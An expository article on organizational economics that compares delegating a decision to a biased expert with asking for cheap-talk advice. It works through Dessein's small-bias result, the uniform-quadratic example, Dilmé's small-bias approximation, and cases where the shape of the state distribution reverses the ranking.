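# Delegation versus communication with a biased expert: how far the small-bias result holds

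## The comparison and its standard example

In the economics of organizations, the problem of delegation versus communication concerns a person who has the right to make a decision but knows less about it than an expert whose interests differ from hers. She can let the expert decide, or she can ask for advice and decide herself. If she delegates, the decision will draw on everything the expert knows, but it will serve interests slightly different from her own. If she asks for advice, the expert has a reason to distort it and she has a reason to discount it. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) gives the best-known answer, which is that she should delegate, provided that the conflict of interest is small compared with her own uncertainty.

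*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani 2000) uses the example of an investor who must decide what share of her savings to put into a fund. The right share depends on facts that her advisory firm knows and she does not. The firm wants her to do well so that she stays a customer, but the company that sells the fund also pays the firm a commission on the money she invests. Whatever the facts are, the firm would therefore like her to invest somewhat more than is best for her. If she signs a mandate that lets the firm place the money, it will invest that extra amount. If she only asks for a recommendation, she will know that it is slanted and will have to work out how much of it to believe.

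The investor is the principal, whose interests count in the comparison and who initially holds the right to decide. The firm is the agent. The state is the fact that determines the best action, and only the agent sees it. The bias, b, is the distance between the agent's and the principal's ideal actions in the same state. Under full delegation, the agent may take any action and the principal cannot overrule it. Under communication, the agent sends a message and the principal then decides. Economists call such a message cheap talk because the agent gives up nothing by sending it and the principal cannot verify it.

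*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes the choice between delegation and communication as one between a loss of control and a loss of information. Under delegation, the principal loses control because the agent takes its own ideal action instead of hers. Under communication, she loses information because a biased agent's messages are vague. Dessein showed that the loss of information is larger when the bias is small. This is not obvious, since a nearly loyal adviser might be expected to give nearly perfect advice.

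### The uniform-quadratic case

Most comparisons of the two losses start from one example. The state x is a number between 0 and 1, here the share of her savings that the investor ought to put into the fund. The principal knows only that x is uniformly distributed, meaning every value is equally likely. If the action is a, her loss is (a − x)², the squared distance from her ideal action, and the agent's loss is (a − x − b)². With b = 0.05, the firm would like her to invest 45% when 40% is right. Squaring makes small errors matter very little and large ones much more, so an error of ten percentage points causes four times the loss of an error of five.

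Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, observes that most of the literature on cheap talk analyses variations of this case because more general versions are difficult, and often impossible, to solve. Dilmé thinks the restriction loses a good deal of generality. Economists still rely on the example, as in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026).

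Full delegation takes one line to work out. The agent sees x and chooses x + b. The error is b in every state, so the principal's expected loss is b². (When x is close to 1 the agent's choice lies above 1, which for the investor would mean borrowing to invest. The formula assumes that nothing stops the agent from doing this.)

That loss depends on the principal not overruling the firm. Once the firm has chosen 45%, an investor who knows that b = 0.05 can infer that 40% was right, and she would like to change the figure. If she could, the firm would foresee the correction and choose something else, and they would be back to sending and interpreting messages. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes on cheap talk, Wolitzky (2024) likewise explains that the two arrangements differ because a principal who only listens cannot commit to a rule for responding to what she hears, while delegation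 gives her such a commitment.

### What a biased agent can credibly report

Communication needs more work, because the agent cannot simply tell the truth. Suppose that the firm had a separate message for every state and that the investor could decode them all. She would then take her own ideal action each time. But in state 0.40 the firm would do better by sending the message that belongs to 0.45, since that would bring about exactly the investment it wants. The same temptation exists whatever the code is, so no equilibrium reveals the state in full. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither party gains by departing alone, with the principal drawing correct inferences from what she hears.)

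Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in every equilibrium the agent in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. Economists call this a partition equilibrium because the intervals divide up the range of possible states. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a corrected proof, so the theorem still holds.

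In the uniform-quadratic case the behaviour of the agent at the boundaries fixes the intervals. Take two neighbouring intervals, the lower of width w and the upper of width v, that meet at the state x. On hearing the lower message the principal chooses the middle of the lower interval, which is w/2 below x. On hearing the upper message she chooses a point v/2 above x. An agent who observes exactly x must find these two actions equally good. If it strictly preferred the upper one, so would an agent who observed a state slightly below x, and that agent would send the upper message too, so the boundary would not hold. Equally good means equally far from the agent's ideal action, x + b. Hence

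w/2 + b = v/2 − b, which gives v = w + 4b.

Every interval is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. Higher messages have to be vaguer because the agent always wants to push the action up, and it would exaggerate at the boundary unless the next message were vague enough to push the action up too far.

The same rule limits the number of messages. If the lowest interval has width w, then N intervals have widths w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on, and together they must fill the range from 0 to 1:

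Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

The lowest interval must have positive width, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists only when 2N(N − 1)b < 1. Three intervals require b < 1/12 and two require b < 1/4, so the agent can convey nothing once the bias reaches 1/4.

Now for the loss. Inside an interval of width w the principal's best action is the midpoint, and her expected squared error there is w²/12. Weighting each interval by its probability, which is also w, and adding up gives an expected loss under communication of

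1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what N equal intervals would cost. The second is the extra cost of their being unequal. (Ottaviani's draft prints 12N where 12N² is correct, and the slip carries over into a remark there that the loss shrinks with the square root of b. For small b the loss is in fact about b/3.)

### The two losses in numbers

Let the bias be 0.05. At most three intervals are possible, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 is below the limit of 1, while four intervals would give 1.2. The lowest interval has width (1 − 0.6)/3, or 0.133, and the other two have widths 0.333 and 0.533. The firm therefore tells the investor only whether the right share is below 13%, between 13% and 47%, or above 47%, and the investor responds with 6.7%, 30% or 73.3%. When the right share is exactly 13.3%, the firm is indifferent between the first two messages, because it would like 18.3%, which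 is 11.7 percentage points from both 6.7% and 30%.

The principal's expected loss under communication is 1/108 + 0.0025 × 8/3, or 0.0159. Under full delegation it is 0.05², or 0.0025, less than a sixth as much. The investor's typical (root-mean-square) error in choosing the share is 12.6 percentage points after asking for advice and 5 after signing the mandate. Almost four fifths of the loss under communication comes from the top interval, where the message is vaguest and the error can reach 27 points. Communication does better only in states within 5 points of one of the three midpoints, which make up 30% of the range.

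A smaller bias improves the advice but increases the ratio of the loss under communication to the loss under delegation. With b = 0.01, seven intervals are possible (2 × 7 × 6 × 0.01 = 0.84, and eight would give 1.12). The loss under communication falls to 1/588 + 0.0001 × 16, or 0.0033. The loss under delegation falls to 0.0001, about 1/33 of the loss under communication. If the investor insists on deciding for herself, her typical error is 5.7 percentage points, although the adviser's preferred choice differs from hers by only one point.

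| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Loss under communication | Loss under full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Delegation wins in every row but the last, and the algebra confirms the pattern. Subtracting b² from the loss under communication leaves

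1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3,

which is positive whenever N is 2 or more. So full delegation is better for every bias at which the agent could have said anything informative, that is, for every b below 1/4. When two intervals are the most that the bias allows, the advantage of delegation is exactly 1/48, whatever b is. Ottaviani draws the awkward conclusion that within this model there is no real trade-off between delegating and listening to informative advice.

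When the bias b is above 1/4, the firm's messages carry no information, so the principal's alternative to delegation is to decide without advice. She then chooses 0.5 and has an expected loss of 1/12. Delegation has a loss of b², so it is better as long as b is below 1/(2√3), about 0.289. Between 0.25 and 0.289, the investor learns nothing from the firm's messages but should still let it place her money. Above 0.289, she does better to ignore the firm. The threshold bias of the uniform-quadratic case, below which full delegation beats communication, is therefore 0.289. This is also the standard deviation of the state, which measures the principal's uncertainty before she hears anything, so in this example Dessein's condition compares bias and uncertainty on the same scale.

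The agent also prefers delegation, because it then gets its ideal action in every state and loses nothing. Under communication it bears the same loss from vagueness as the principal, plus b², as Wolitzky shows for quadratic losses in general. With b = 0.05, the agent's total loss is 0.0184. So for any bias below the threshold, both parties prefer delegation before the state is known.

### Which equilibrium the comparison uses

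The comparison above favors communication because it uses the cheap-talk equilibrium with the lowest loss for the principal. A cheap-talk game has several equilibria, always including a "babbling" one in which the agent says the same thing in every state, the principal ignores it, and neither can gain by changing behavior alone. With b = 0.05, there are equilibria with one, two and three intervals, and the principal's losses in them are 0.0833, 0.0233 and 0.0159.

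There are decent reasons for that choice. Before the state is known, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Dilmé gives a methodological reason: efficient equilibria put a lower bound on the damage that strategic talk does. Other economists have looked for arguments that rule out the other equilibria. One of these, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, considers the agent in the lowest state, 0. Everyone knows that the agent is biased upwards, so a confession that the state is 0 ought to be believable, and an equilibrium in which the agent would rather confess looks unstable. With b = 0.05, the agent in state 0 wants an action of 0.05. It would rather confess and get 0 than accept the 0.5 it gets from babbling or the 0.2 it gets from the two-interval equilibrium. Only the most informative equilibrium, which has three intervals, passes this test, because it gives the agent 0.067,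 which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is.

Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reach the same equilibrium differently. They assume that messages have a natural order and that both parties respect it, so that a higher message never stands for a lower state or leads to a lower action. They show that repeatedly discarding dominated strategies (those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse) leaves only the most informative equilibrium. The parties also reach this equilibrium if each keeps adjusting to the other's last strategy. The result requires a regularity condition, which the uniform-quadratic case meets.

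None of this guarantees that a real investor and a real firm will find the best equilibrium when they communicate. Delegation avoids this risk. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), by Pavel Ilinov and three co-authors, makes this point for a related model, in which communication can leave the parties stuck in an uninformative equilibrium but delegation has a unique equilibrium. In the uniform-quadratic case, assuming the best communication equilibrium only strengthens the result, because delegation beats even that one. The assumption matters more in models where communication does better than delegation, because the principal gets that advantage only if she and the agent coordinate well.

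### Where the question came from

Research on delegation and research on communication developed separately. Bengt Holmström studied delegation in 1977 and published the work in 1984 as *On the Theory of Delegation*. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) traces the whole literature on delegation to that paper. Holmström's principal fixes a set of permitted actions in advance and lets the agent choose among them, without any messages. In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, the principal can't fix anything in advance and relies only on the agent's messages. Both works used versions of the uniform-quadratic example, but to answer different questions.

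Dessein compared delegation with communication in a 1999 working paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2002, and proved a version of the small-bias result that holds well beyond the uniform distribution. Ottaviani's May 2000 draft, which cites the working paper, contains the explicit calculation for the uniform-quadratic case.

### What the example assumes

Besides a uniform state, the calculation relies on the following assumptions.

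- The state can take any value on a continuum. The boundary argument needs an agent that can always exaggerate by just a little. Wolitzky points out that with a short list of equally likely states a sufficiently small bias permits full honesty, because the smallest available lie overshoots.
- Losses are smooth, so that an error close to zero costs next to nothing. This is why a delegated agent with b = 0.01 does so little harm.
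- The agent knows the state exactly, and the principal has no information of her own. *Informational control and organizational design*, a journal article on the precision of an expert's knowledge, finds that restricting that precision can reverse Dessein's ranking.
- The bias is the same in every state, and the principal knows what it is. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) made the expert's bias uncertain and found that the decision-maker may then prefer to keep control and ask for advice.
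- Nothing limits the delegated agent. Holmström's principal, who rules out some actions beforehand, does better than one who hands over everything.
- The agent speaks once, directly to the principal, and she then decides. There is no second round and no go-between.
- Messages are purely strategic. The agent has no scruple about misleading the principal, and she never takes a message at face value. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that laboratory experiments typically find cheap talk far more informative than standard theory predicts.

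## Why delegation wins when the bias is small

As the bias shrinks, the loss of control and the loss of information both go to zero, but the loss of control does so much faster. This is true in the uniform-quadratic case, for reasons that do not depend on the uniform distribution or, in any essential way, on the squared loss. The result therefore extends to many other cases.

### How fast each loss shrinks

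A delegated agent misses the principal's ideal action by exactly the bias, b. If her loss is smooth and is smallest when the error is zero, its graph is flat there, so a small error causes a loss proportional to its square. Halving the bias therefore cuts her loss from delegating to a quarter.

Under communication, the error depends on the width of the intervals. Advice could do as well as delegation only if the intervals were just a few times as wide as the bias. The boundary condition rules that out, because each interval is 4b narrower than the one above it and the intervals must extend down to 0 before their width shrinks to zero.

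Suppose that b = 0.0001, so the firm would like the investor to put in one hundredth of a percentage point more than is best for her, and that the interval just below 0.5 were 0.01 wide. The next one down would be 0.0096 wide, the one after that 0.0092, and after 25 intervals the width would reach zero. Together they would cover only about an eighth of the range, leaving the states below 0.375 without any message. For the intervals to reach 0, the one just below 0.5 must be about 0.02 wide, which is 200 times the bias.

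The same reasoning gives the width at any state. Intervals that shrink from w to nothing in steps of 4b number about w/(4b), and their average width is w/2, so together they cover a distance of w²/(8b). That distance has to equal x, the distance down to 0. Hence, approximately,

w = √(8bx).

The principal's expected squared error inside an interval of width w is w²/12, which is now 2bx/3. Averaging over a uniform state gives a loss of b/3. For b = 0.01, this approximation is 0.0033, which matches the exact loss to four decimal places. For b = 0.05, it is 0.0167, compared with an exact loss of 0.0159.

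So the loss is of order b under communication and of order b² under delegation, and the first is about 1/(3b) times the second. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof describe the bias in information transmission as "an order of magnitude larger" than the bias in decision-making after delegation. Communication produces the smaller error over 30% of the range of states at b = 0.05, but only 14% at b = 0.01 and 1.4% at b = 0.0001.

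A nearly loyal adviser can still give nearly perfect advice. Spector (2000), in *Pure communication between agents with close preferences*, showed that the most informative equilibrium approaches full information transmission as the two parties' preferences converge. *Proximate preferences and almost full revelation in the Crawford–Sobel game* (2014) establishes almost full revelation for Crawford and Sobel's general model. But a delegated agent's decisions also become perfect in the limit, so the choice between delegation and communication depends on how quickly each approaches that limit as the bias shrinks.

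### Dessein's proposition

According to Ottaviani, the general result in Dessein's 1999 working paper holds when preferences are convex and symmetric and the agent's bias is additive and small enough. The distribution of the state may be more general than the uniform one. An additive bias is the same in every state, and Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof make explicit that both parties must know it.

Under a symmetric loss, overshooting is as bad as undershooting by the same amount. An agent at the boundary between two intervals therefore compares only how far each interval's action is from the agent's ideal, as in the quadratic case. If the state is uniformly distributed, the principal still chooses midpoints, so the intervals are the same as before for every symmetric convex loss, and only the loss from an error of a given size changes.

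Convexity means that each further unit of error costs at least as much as the one before. A variable error is then at least as costly as a constant error of the same average size. Delegation produces a constant error of b. So if the average error under communication is larger than b, delegation has the lower loss, whatever the exact shape of the loss function. In the uniform case with N intervals the average error is

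1/(4N) + b²N(N² − 1)/3,

and in the most informative equilibrium this is larger than b for every bias below 1/4. With b = 0.05 it is 10.3 percentage points against 5. For a uniform state, then, delegation beats informative communication under any loss that is convex and symmetric, and the squares in the standard example were only a convenience.

Non-uniform distributions are harder to analyze. The principal no longer chooses the midpoint of an interval, because some states in it are more likely than others. The intervals also no longer grow by a fixed amount.

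### An approximation for other distributions

Dilmé avoids the difficulty by studying only what happens as the bias becomes small. The density f(x) measures how likely the states near x are. Dilmé assumes that it is continuous, strictly positive from 0 to 1, and differentiable with a bounded slope. Such a density is almost flat across a short enough interval, so the principal's problem inside each interval closely resembles the uniform one.

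The central quantity is c(x), which Dilmé calls the coarseness of communication. It is the limit, as b goes to zero, of the squared width of the interval containing x, divided by b. In the uniform case, c(x) = 8x by the formula for w above. Two things determine how c(x) changes with x.

When the agent's bias is b and neighbouring intervals have widths w and w + 4b, their squared widths differ by about 8bw. This change occurs over a distance w, so the squared width divided by b rises by about 8 per unit of distance.

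The other is the principal's own lean. If higher states are likelier, she responds to a vague message with an action above the midpoint of the interval. The distance above the midpoint, call it d, is approximately (w²/12) × f′(x)/f(x), where f′ is the slope of the density. Both of the actions that the agent compares at a boundary move up by about d, and the boundary condition becomes

v = w + 4(b − d).

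Her lean is thus subtracted from the agent's bias. An investor who already expects a high share to be right will read a vague message generously, which gives the firm part of the push that it wants and leaves it less reason to exaggerate. When low states are likelier, d is negative and her caution adds to the conflict. Putting the two effects together gives Dilmé's differential equation, here for a constant bias:

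c′(x) = 8 − (2/3) × (f′(x)/f(x)) × c(x).

The equation has many solutions, one for each starting value at x = 0. Efficient equilibria, those that no other equilibrium improves on for both parties, correspond to the lowest solution that never becomes negative. With an upward bias that solution starts from c(0) = 0, and it is

c(x) = 8 × [the integral of f(t)^(2/3) from t = 0 to x] / f(x)^(2/3).

Each state contributes w²/12 to the expected loss under communication, so that loss is approximately b × E[c]/12, where E[c] is the average of c over all states, weighted by their probability.

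If c were zero over some stretch of states, the equation would give it a slope of 8 there, so it could not stay zero. E[c] is therefore positive for every density that meets the conditions, and the loss under communication is a positive multiple of b. The loss under delegation is still b², because the agent's error does not depend on how likely the states are. Delegation therefore gives the smaller loss whenever the bias is below some threshold.

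This conclusion doesn't depend on which equilibrium the parties play. Dilmé shows that when they use far fewer messages than the bias allows, the loss falls even more slowly than b. Dilmé also notes that the agent is worse off because it can't commit to telling the whole truth. If it could, the principal would take her ideal action and the agent would lose only b². In the uniform case with b = 0.05, that is less than a seventh of what the agent loses in equilibrium.

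### Three densities

For a uniform state, the density is 1 everywhere, so c(x) = 8x, which averages 4. The loss is therefore 4b/12 = b/3, as before.

If the density is 2x, the investor thinks a high share more likely than a low one, and the formula gives c(x) = 4.8x. Her belief that high shares are more likely offsets two fifths of the firm's bias in every state, which lowers the coefficient from 8 to 4.8. High states get more weight in the average, so E[c] is 4.8 × 2/3 = 3.2, and the loss is about 0.267b.

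With the mirror image, 2(1 − x), low shares are likelier and the firm pushes against her expectations. Here

c(x) = 4.8 × [(1 − x)^(−2/3) − (1 − x)].

This is larger than 8x in every state above 0. At x = 0.5 it is 5.2 instead of 4, and it grows without limit near the top of the range. The average of c is still exactly 4, and the loss is b/3, as in the uniform case. This is because the messages are vaguer, but the likely states are now the low ones, where communication is most precise.

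Neither sloping density satisfies Dilmé's conditions, since each falls to zero at one end, but Dilmé treats them as limiting cases of densities that do. Solving the boundary conditions directly for b = 0.05 tests the approximation. The most informative equilibrium has boundaries at 0.056, 0.252 and 0.566 for the density 2x, and at 0.042 and 0.297 for 2(1 − x).

| Density of the state | Approximate loss under communication | Approximation at b = 0.05 | Exact loss at b = 0.05 | Messages at b = 0.05 |
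|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.333b | 0.0167 | 0.0159 | 3 |
| 2x | 0.267b | 0.0133 | 0.0126 | 4 |
| 2(1 − x) | 0.333b | 0.0167 | 0.0158 | 3 |

The loss under delegation is 0.0025 in all three rows, at most a fifth of the loss under communication. The two sloping densities have the same variance, and their losses under communication differ only because of the direction of the bias. An adviser conveys more when the bias is towards what the principal already considers likely than when it is away from it.

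### A bias that changes with the state

Dilmé's model also allows the disagreement to vary with x. The agent's ideal action is then x + b × s(x), where b is the size of the bias and the fixed function s(x) describes its shape. In the differential equation, s(x) multiplies the 8. The loss under delegation becomes b² times the average of s(x)², so the two losses keep their orders of magnitude, though the constants can change a good deal.

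Suppose the state is uniformly distributed and two firms agree with the investor when the right share is 50%. One firm exaggerates in both directions, wanting more than she does above 50% and less below, with s(x) = 2x − 1. The other prefers balanced portfolios and always wants a share closer to the middle, with s(x) = 1 − 2x. In any state the two firms disagree with her by the same amount, so her expected loss from delegating to either is b²/3. Her expected loss from communication is about b/18 with the exaggerating firm and b/9 with the moderate one.

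The difference comes from where communication is precise. With the exaggerating firm, it is most precise at 50%, where there is no disagreement, and coarser towards both ends. With the moderate firm, it is precise at the ends, where the disagreement is greatest, and coarsest in the middle. When b = 0.05, the loss is 0.0028 with the exaggerating firm's advice, 0.0056 with the moderate firm's, and 0.0008 under delegation to either.

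Dilmé's own example of the moderate type is a central bank that speaks to the private sector. The bank cares about a long-term goal as well as current conditions, so it prefers a more moderate response than the private sector does. With advisers of this kind, less conflict can make communication worse. Suppose the moderate firm's bias halves above 50% and stays the same below 50%. The firm's downward bias in high states had made its messages more precise again towards the top. That bias is now weaker, so the loss under communication rises from 0.111b to 0.125b. The loss under delegation falls by more than a third, because a delegated agent does less harm where it disagrees less with the investor.

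### What counts as a small bias

With general preferences, no single number b measures the bias, so "small" could mean several things. In an appendix, Dilmé replaces the squared losses with a wide class of payoff functions. The principal's payoff is highest at x and the agent's at x + b × s(x). Both functions are smooth and strictly curved at their peaks, and both parties want higher actions in higher states.

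New terms then enter the differential equation. For instance, if the principal loses more from mistakes in high states, she shifts her decision upwards, as she would if high states were more likely. Other terms correct for asymmetry in either party's losses. All of them multiply c(x), so they change how coarse communication is but can't eliminate the coarseness. The loss remains of order b under communication and b² under delegation.

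In this theorem, a small bias means that the two ideal actions are close together in every state, so it is not enough for serious disagreement to be rare. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof designed a laboratory game in which a manager and a worker want the same project in three states and have opposed preferences in a fourth. They measure how well the two players' interests are aligned by the probability that the fourth state doesn't occur. Raising that probability makes the conflict less frequent but no milder, because in the fourth state the worker's favourite project still gives the manager 10 points instead of 120. Dilmé's approximation doesn't apply to such conflicts.

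Spector (2002), in *Failure of communication despite close preferences*, analysed a class of cheap-talk games in which communication may fail even though preferences are very close. The convergence to full revelation therefore holds in the Crawford–Sobel model and others like it, but not in all cheap-talk games.

### A threshold for each distribution

The small-bias result assumes quadratic losses and a constant bias. For each distribution that meets Dilmé's conditions, there is a positive threshold for the bias below which full delegation beats every communication equilibrium. This threshold may depend on the distribution, and the theorem does not provide a single one that works for all distributions.

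Part of the reason is scale. If the investor already knows that the right share lies between 40% and 50%, and considers every value in that range equally likely, the threshold falls from 0.289 to 0.029, because everything in the example shrinks by a factor of ten. The threshold still equals the standard deviation of the state. Dessein accounts for this scaling by measuring the conflict "relative to the principal's uncertainty".

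When losses are quadratic, the threshold below which delegation beats communication can't exceed the standard deviation of the state. A principal who delegates loses b², where b is the agent's bias, and one who ignores the agent loses the variance of the state, so delegation is worse whenever b exceeds the standard deviation. For the uniform distribution, the standard example, the threshold equals the standard deviation. By this measure it is as favorable to delegation as any distribution could be, and others may have thresholds well below their standard deviation.

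We can't use Dilmé's formula to calculate how far below the standard deviation the threshold lies. Setting b² equal to b × E[c]/12 gives a threshold of 0.333 for the uniform density and for 2(1 − x), and 0.267 for 2x. All three exceed the corresponding standard deviations, which are 0.289 for the uniform density and 0.236 for the other two, so none can be right. The formula is an approximation for biases approaching zero, and a bias near the threshold is too large for it to be accurate.

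The bias must be small for the approximation to be accurate, and how small depends on the density. The argument relied on intervals so short that the density hardly changes across them. For a roughly uniform state, the widest interval measures about √(8b). If the density has a peak or a dip only a tenth of the range wide, the intervals become shorter than that feature only once b is below about 0.00125, and they must be much shorter for the approximation to be accurate. Narrower features require a smaller bias, so no single threshold works for every density. A principal who knows only that her adviser's bias is 1% of the range therefore can't conclude from the theorem that she should delegate. She also needs to know something about the distribution of the state.

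## How the shape of the state distribution changes the result

The variance of the state measures how uncertain the principal is, but it does not by itself determine whether she should delegate. Two distributions with the same variance can call for opposite decisions, and a distribution with a much larger variance can have a much smaller threshold bias for delegation. The threshold equals the standard deviation in the uniform-quadratic case, but not in general.

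### Two clusters

Suppose the investor should put between 0% and 10% of her savings in the fund if it is unsound, and between 90% and 100% if it is sound, with every value in these two ranges equally likely. The standard deviation of the state is then 0.451, compared with 0.289 when all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Going by the standard deviation, she should be more willing to delegate than in that uniform case.

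If the firm can say only "low" or "high", the investor responds with 5% or 95%. Her expected loss is then the variance of a uniform distribution of width 0.1, which is 0.01/12, or about 0.00083.

The firm has no reason to say "low" when the state is high, since it always wants her to invest more. It is most tempted to say "high" at the top of the lower cluster, where x = 0.1 and it wants 0.1 + b. This target is 0.05 + b away from the low action and 0.85 − b away from the high one, so the firm reports honestly if b is at most 0.4. With b = 0.1, for example, it would like 20% when 10% is right, but saying "high" would get it 95%.

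The loss under delegation is b², which exceeds the loss of 0.00083 under communication once b is above 0.029. Communication therefore gives the smaller loss for every bias between about 0.029 and 0.4. At b = 0.1, the loss under delegation is twelve times the loss under communication.

Delegation also does better than communication on both sides of that range. When b is below 0.025, the firm can also tell the investor something about where the state lies within a cluster. Each cluster is then the uniform case at a tenth of the scale, so delegation does better there, as before. When b is above 0.4, the firm would always say "high", so without delegation the investor would have to decide without useful advice. Her loss would be the full variance, 0.203, and delegation does better until b reaches the standard deviation.

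| Bias b | Messages | Loss under communication | Loss under full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 0.00061 | 0.00040 |
| 0.03 | 2 | 0.00083 | 0.00090 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.00083 | 0.0100 |
| 0.39 | 2 | 0.00083 | 0.152 |
| 0.42 | 1 | 0.203 | 0.176 |
| 0.46 | 1 | 0.203 | 0.212 |

Smaller clusters lower the threshold further. If each cluster is only 0.01 wide, communication wins from b = 0.0029 up to 0.49, although the standard deviation has risen to 0.495. In general the threshold is the width of a cluster divided by √12, so it goes to zero with the width, while the standard deviation approaches 0.5. (When the clusters are single points, the state has only two possible values and a firm with any bias below 0.5 tells the whole truth.)

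All of this is consistent with the small-bias result, which allows each distribution its own threshold. Dessein's condition, that the bias be small relative to the principal's uncertainty, also remains correct if "uncertainty" means what is left after the firm has reported what it would report honestly anyway. In this example, that is the standard deviation within a cluster, 0.029.

The reversal can also occur without an empty gap. Suppose the states between 0.1 and 0.9 have a total probability of 1%, spread evenly, and b is 0.1. The boundary between "low" and "high" now falls at 0.40, because a firm that sees a state just above 0.40 prefers the high action. The loss under communication doubles to 0.0017, mostly because of the rare middle states, but is still only a sixth of the loss under delegation. With its corners smoothed, this density meets the conditions of Dilmé's theorem, so delegation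 must have the lower loss when the bias is small enough, but 0.1 is too large.

### Beta distributions

Less artificial distributions can also produce the reversal. Symmetric Beta distributions, which are defined on the range from 0 to 1, have a density proportional to (x(1 − x))^(p − 1). The density is uniform when p = 1, peaks in the middle when p is larger, and is highest at the two ends when p is smaller.

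Chen and Gordon (2015), in *Information transmission in nested sender–receiver games*, study when one cheap-talk game transmits more information than another. Roughly, they find that under some conditions the principal does better in the game where the two parties' ideal actions are closer, and they apply this to the choice between centralization and delegation. Deimen and Szalay (2024) report in *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe* that, for a Beta distribution and a constant bias, this application gives conditions on the bias and the variance under which informative communication is possible and beats delegation. No such conditions exist in the uniform-quadratic case.

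For the symmetric members of the family, a sufficient condition for communication to be better than delegation is that b lies between the standard deviation and 1/4. If b is below 1/4, informative communication is possible. An agent in state 0 wants the action b, which is closer to 0 than to the average, 0.5, so the agent would rather reveal the state than get the average. An agent in state 1 would rather have 1 than 0.5. At some state in between, the agent is indifferent between a lower and an upper message, and that state can serve as the boundary. If b is larger than the standard deviation, the principal does better by ignoring the agent than by delegating, and informative advice can only improve on ignoring the agent. No b meets both conditions for the uniform density, whose standard deviation is 0.289, but some do once p exceeds 1.5.

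In this version of the reversal, the investor keeps the decision because she already has a good idea of the right share, and the firm's advice contributes almost nothing. For example, suppose p = 2, which gives a standard deviation of 0.224, and b = 0.23. In the informative equilibrium, the firm reports whether the right share is above or below 3%, and it is below 3% about once in 350 cases. The investor's loss is 0.0494 with this advice, 0.0500 with no advice and 0.0529 under delegation.

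At the other end of the family, advice matters a great deal. With p = 0.1, most of the probability lies close to 0 or 1, much as in the two-cluster example, and the standard deviation is 0.456. A bias of b = 0.2 is less than half the standard deviation, so the condition just derived does not hold. Communication still does clearly better than delegation. An equilibrium with two messages and a boundary at 0.26 has a loss of 0.0217, against 0.0400 under delegation. A condition on the variance can work within the symmetric Beta family only because, on a fixed range, the variance of such a distribution also determines its shape.

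### A disagreement that grows with the state

Deimen and Szalay separate the two influences more cleanly. In their model the state x measures how far conditions depart from what the principal expected. It can be positive or negative, its distribution is symmetric around zero, and an action of zero means keeping to the plan. The agent wants the action y to equal x. The principal wants that too, but she also bears a cost of departing from the plan, so her loss is

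(y − x)² + γy².

The principal's loss is smallest at y = x/(1 + γ). Her ideal action is therefore ax, where x is the state and a = 1/(1 + γ) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the two parties' interests are aligned. (In the standard example, a stood for the action, which is y here.) If a = 0.77 and the agent wants to change the plan by 10 units, the principal wants to change it by 7.7.

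The bias is therefore (1 − a)x. The parties agree completely under normal conditions (x = 0), and their disagreement grows as conditions become more extreme. It can grow without limit if the distribution has no upper limit. The principal's loss is (y − ax)², up to a constant factor and a term that no decision can affect, and the losses below use this form.

Under delegation the agent chooses x and the principal's error is (1 − a)x, so her expected loss is (1 − a)²σ². The variance, σ², is the only feature of the distribution that affects this loss.

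Communication again divides the states into intervals. Because the parties agree at zero, the intervals can become ever finer near it, and the most informative equilibrium has infinitely many messages. Far from zero, the messages are coarse. Even when the state has no upper limit, there is a last boundary, and every state beyond it produces the same message. The proof of this requires a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave), which excludes distributions with two peaks or very heavy tails.

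### Why the variance drops out

Suppose every deviation doubles while the shape of the distribution stays the same. The disagreement in each case then doubles too. Doubling the boundaries and actions of an old equilibrium gives a new equilibrium, because every distance the agent compares has also doubled. Every error doubles, so both losses quadruple and their ranking does not change.

Earlier work had established this for a uniform state, and Deimen and Szalay prove it for any fixed shape. In their oil-drilling example, adding another onshore well much like the existing ones would be a change of this kind, and it gives a company no reason to change who decides.

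The argument depends on the bias growing in proportion to the state. In the uniform-quadratic case, the bias stays the same as the variance grows, so a higher variance favors delegation. Whether more uncertainty is a reason to delegate therefore depends on whether it also increases disagreement.

### Why heavier tails favor delegation

To isolate the effect of shape, Deimen and Szalay change the distribution while holding its variance fixed. They apply an increasing, convex function to the size of each deviation, then rescale everything to restore the original variance. Small deviations end up smaller and large ones larger, which they call an increase in tail risk. A triangular distribution, whose density falls in a straight line on both sides of zero, has more tail risk than a uniform one. The Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides, has more still.

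Making extreme states more likely while holding the variance fixed favors delegation because it makes the agent's advice worse. The principal's expected loss from delegating depends only on the variance, so it does not change, even though the agent's wishes differ most from hers in extreme states.

In one equilibrium with four messages, the agent reports whether the plan needs changing upwards or downwards, and whether by a little or a lot. Let a = 0.75 and the standard deviation be 1. The values below follow from Deimen and Szalay's calculations for this equilibrium.

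| | Uniform | Triangular |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible deviation | 1.73 | 2.45 |
| Boundary between "a little" and "a lot" | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Share of states that produce "a little" | 30% | 39% |
| Principal's action after "a lot" | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Her ideal action in the most extreme state | 1.30 | 1.84 |
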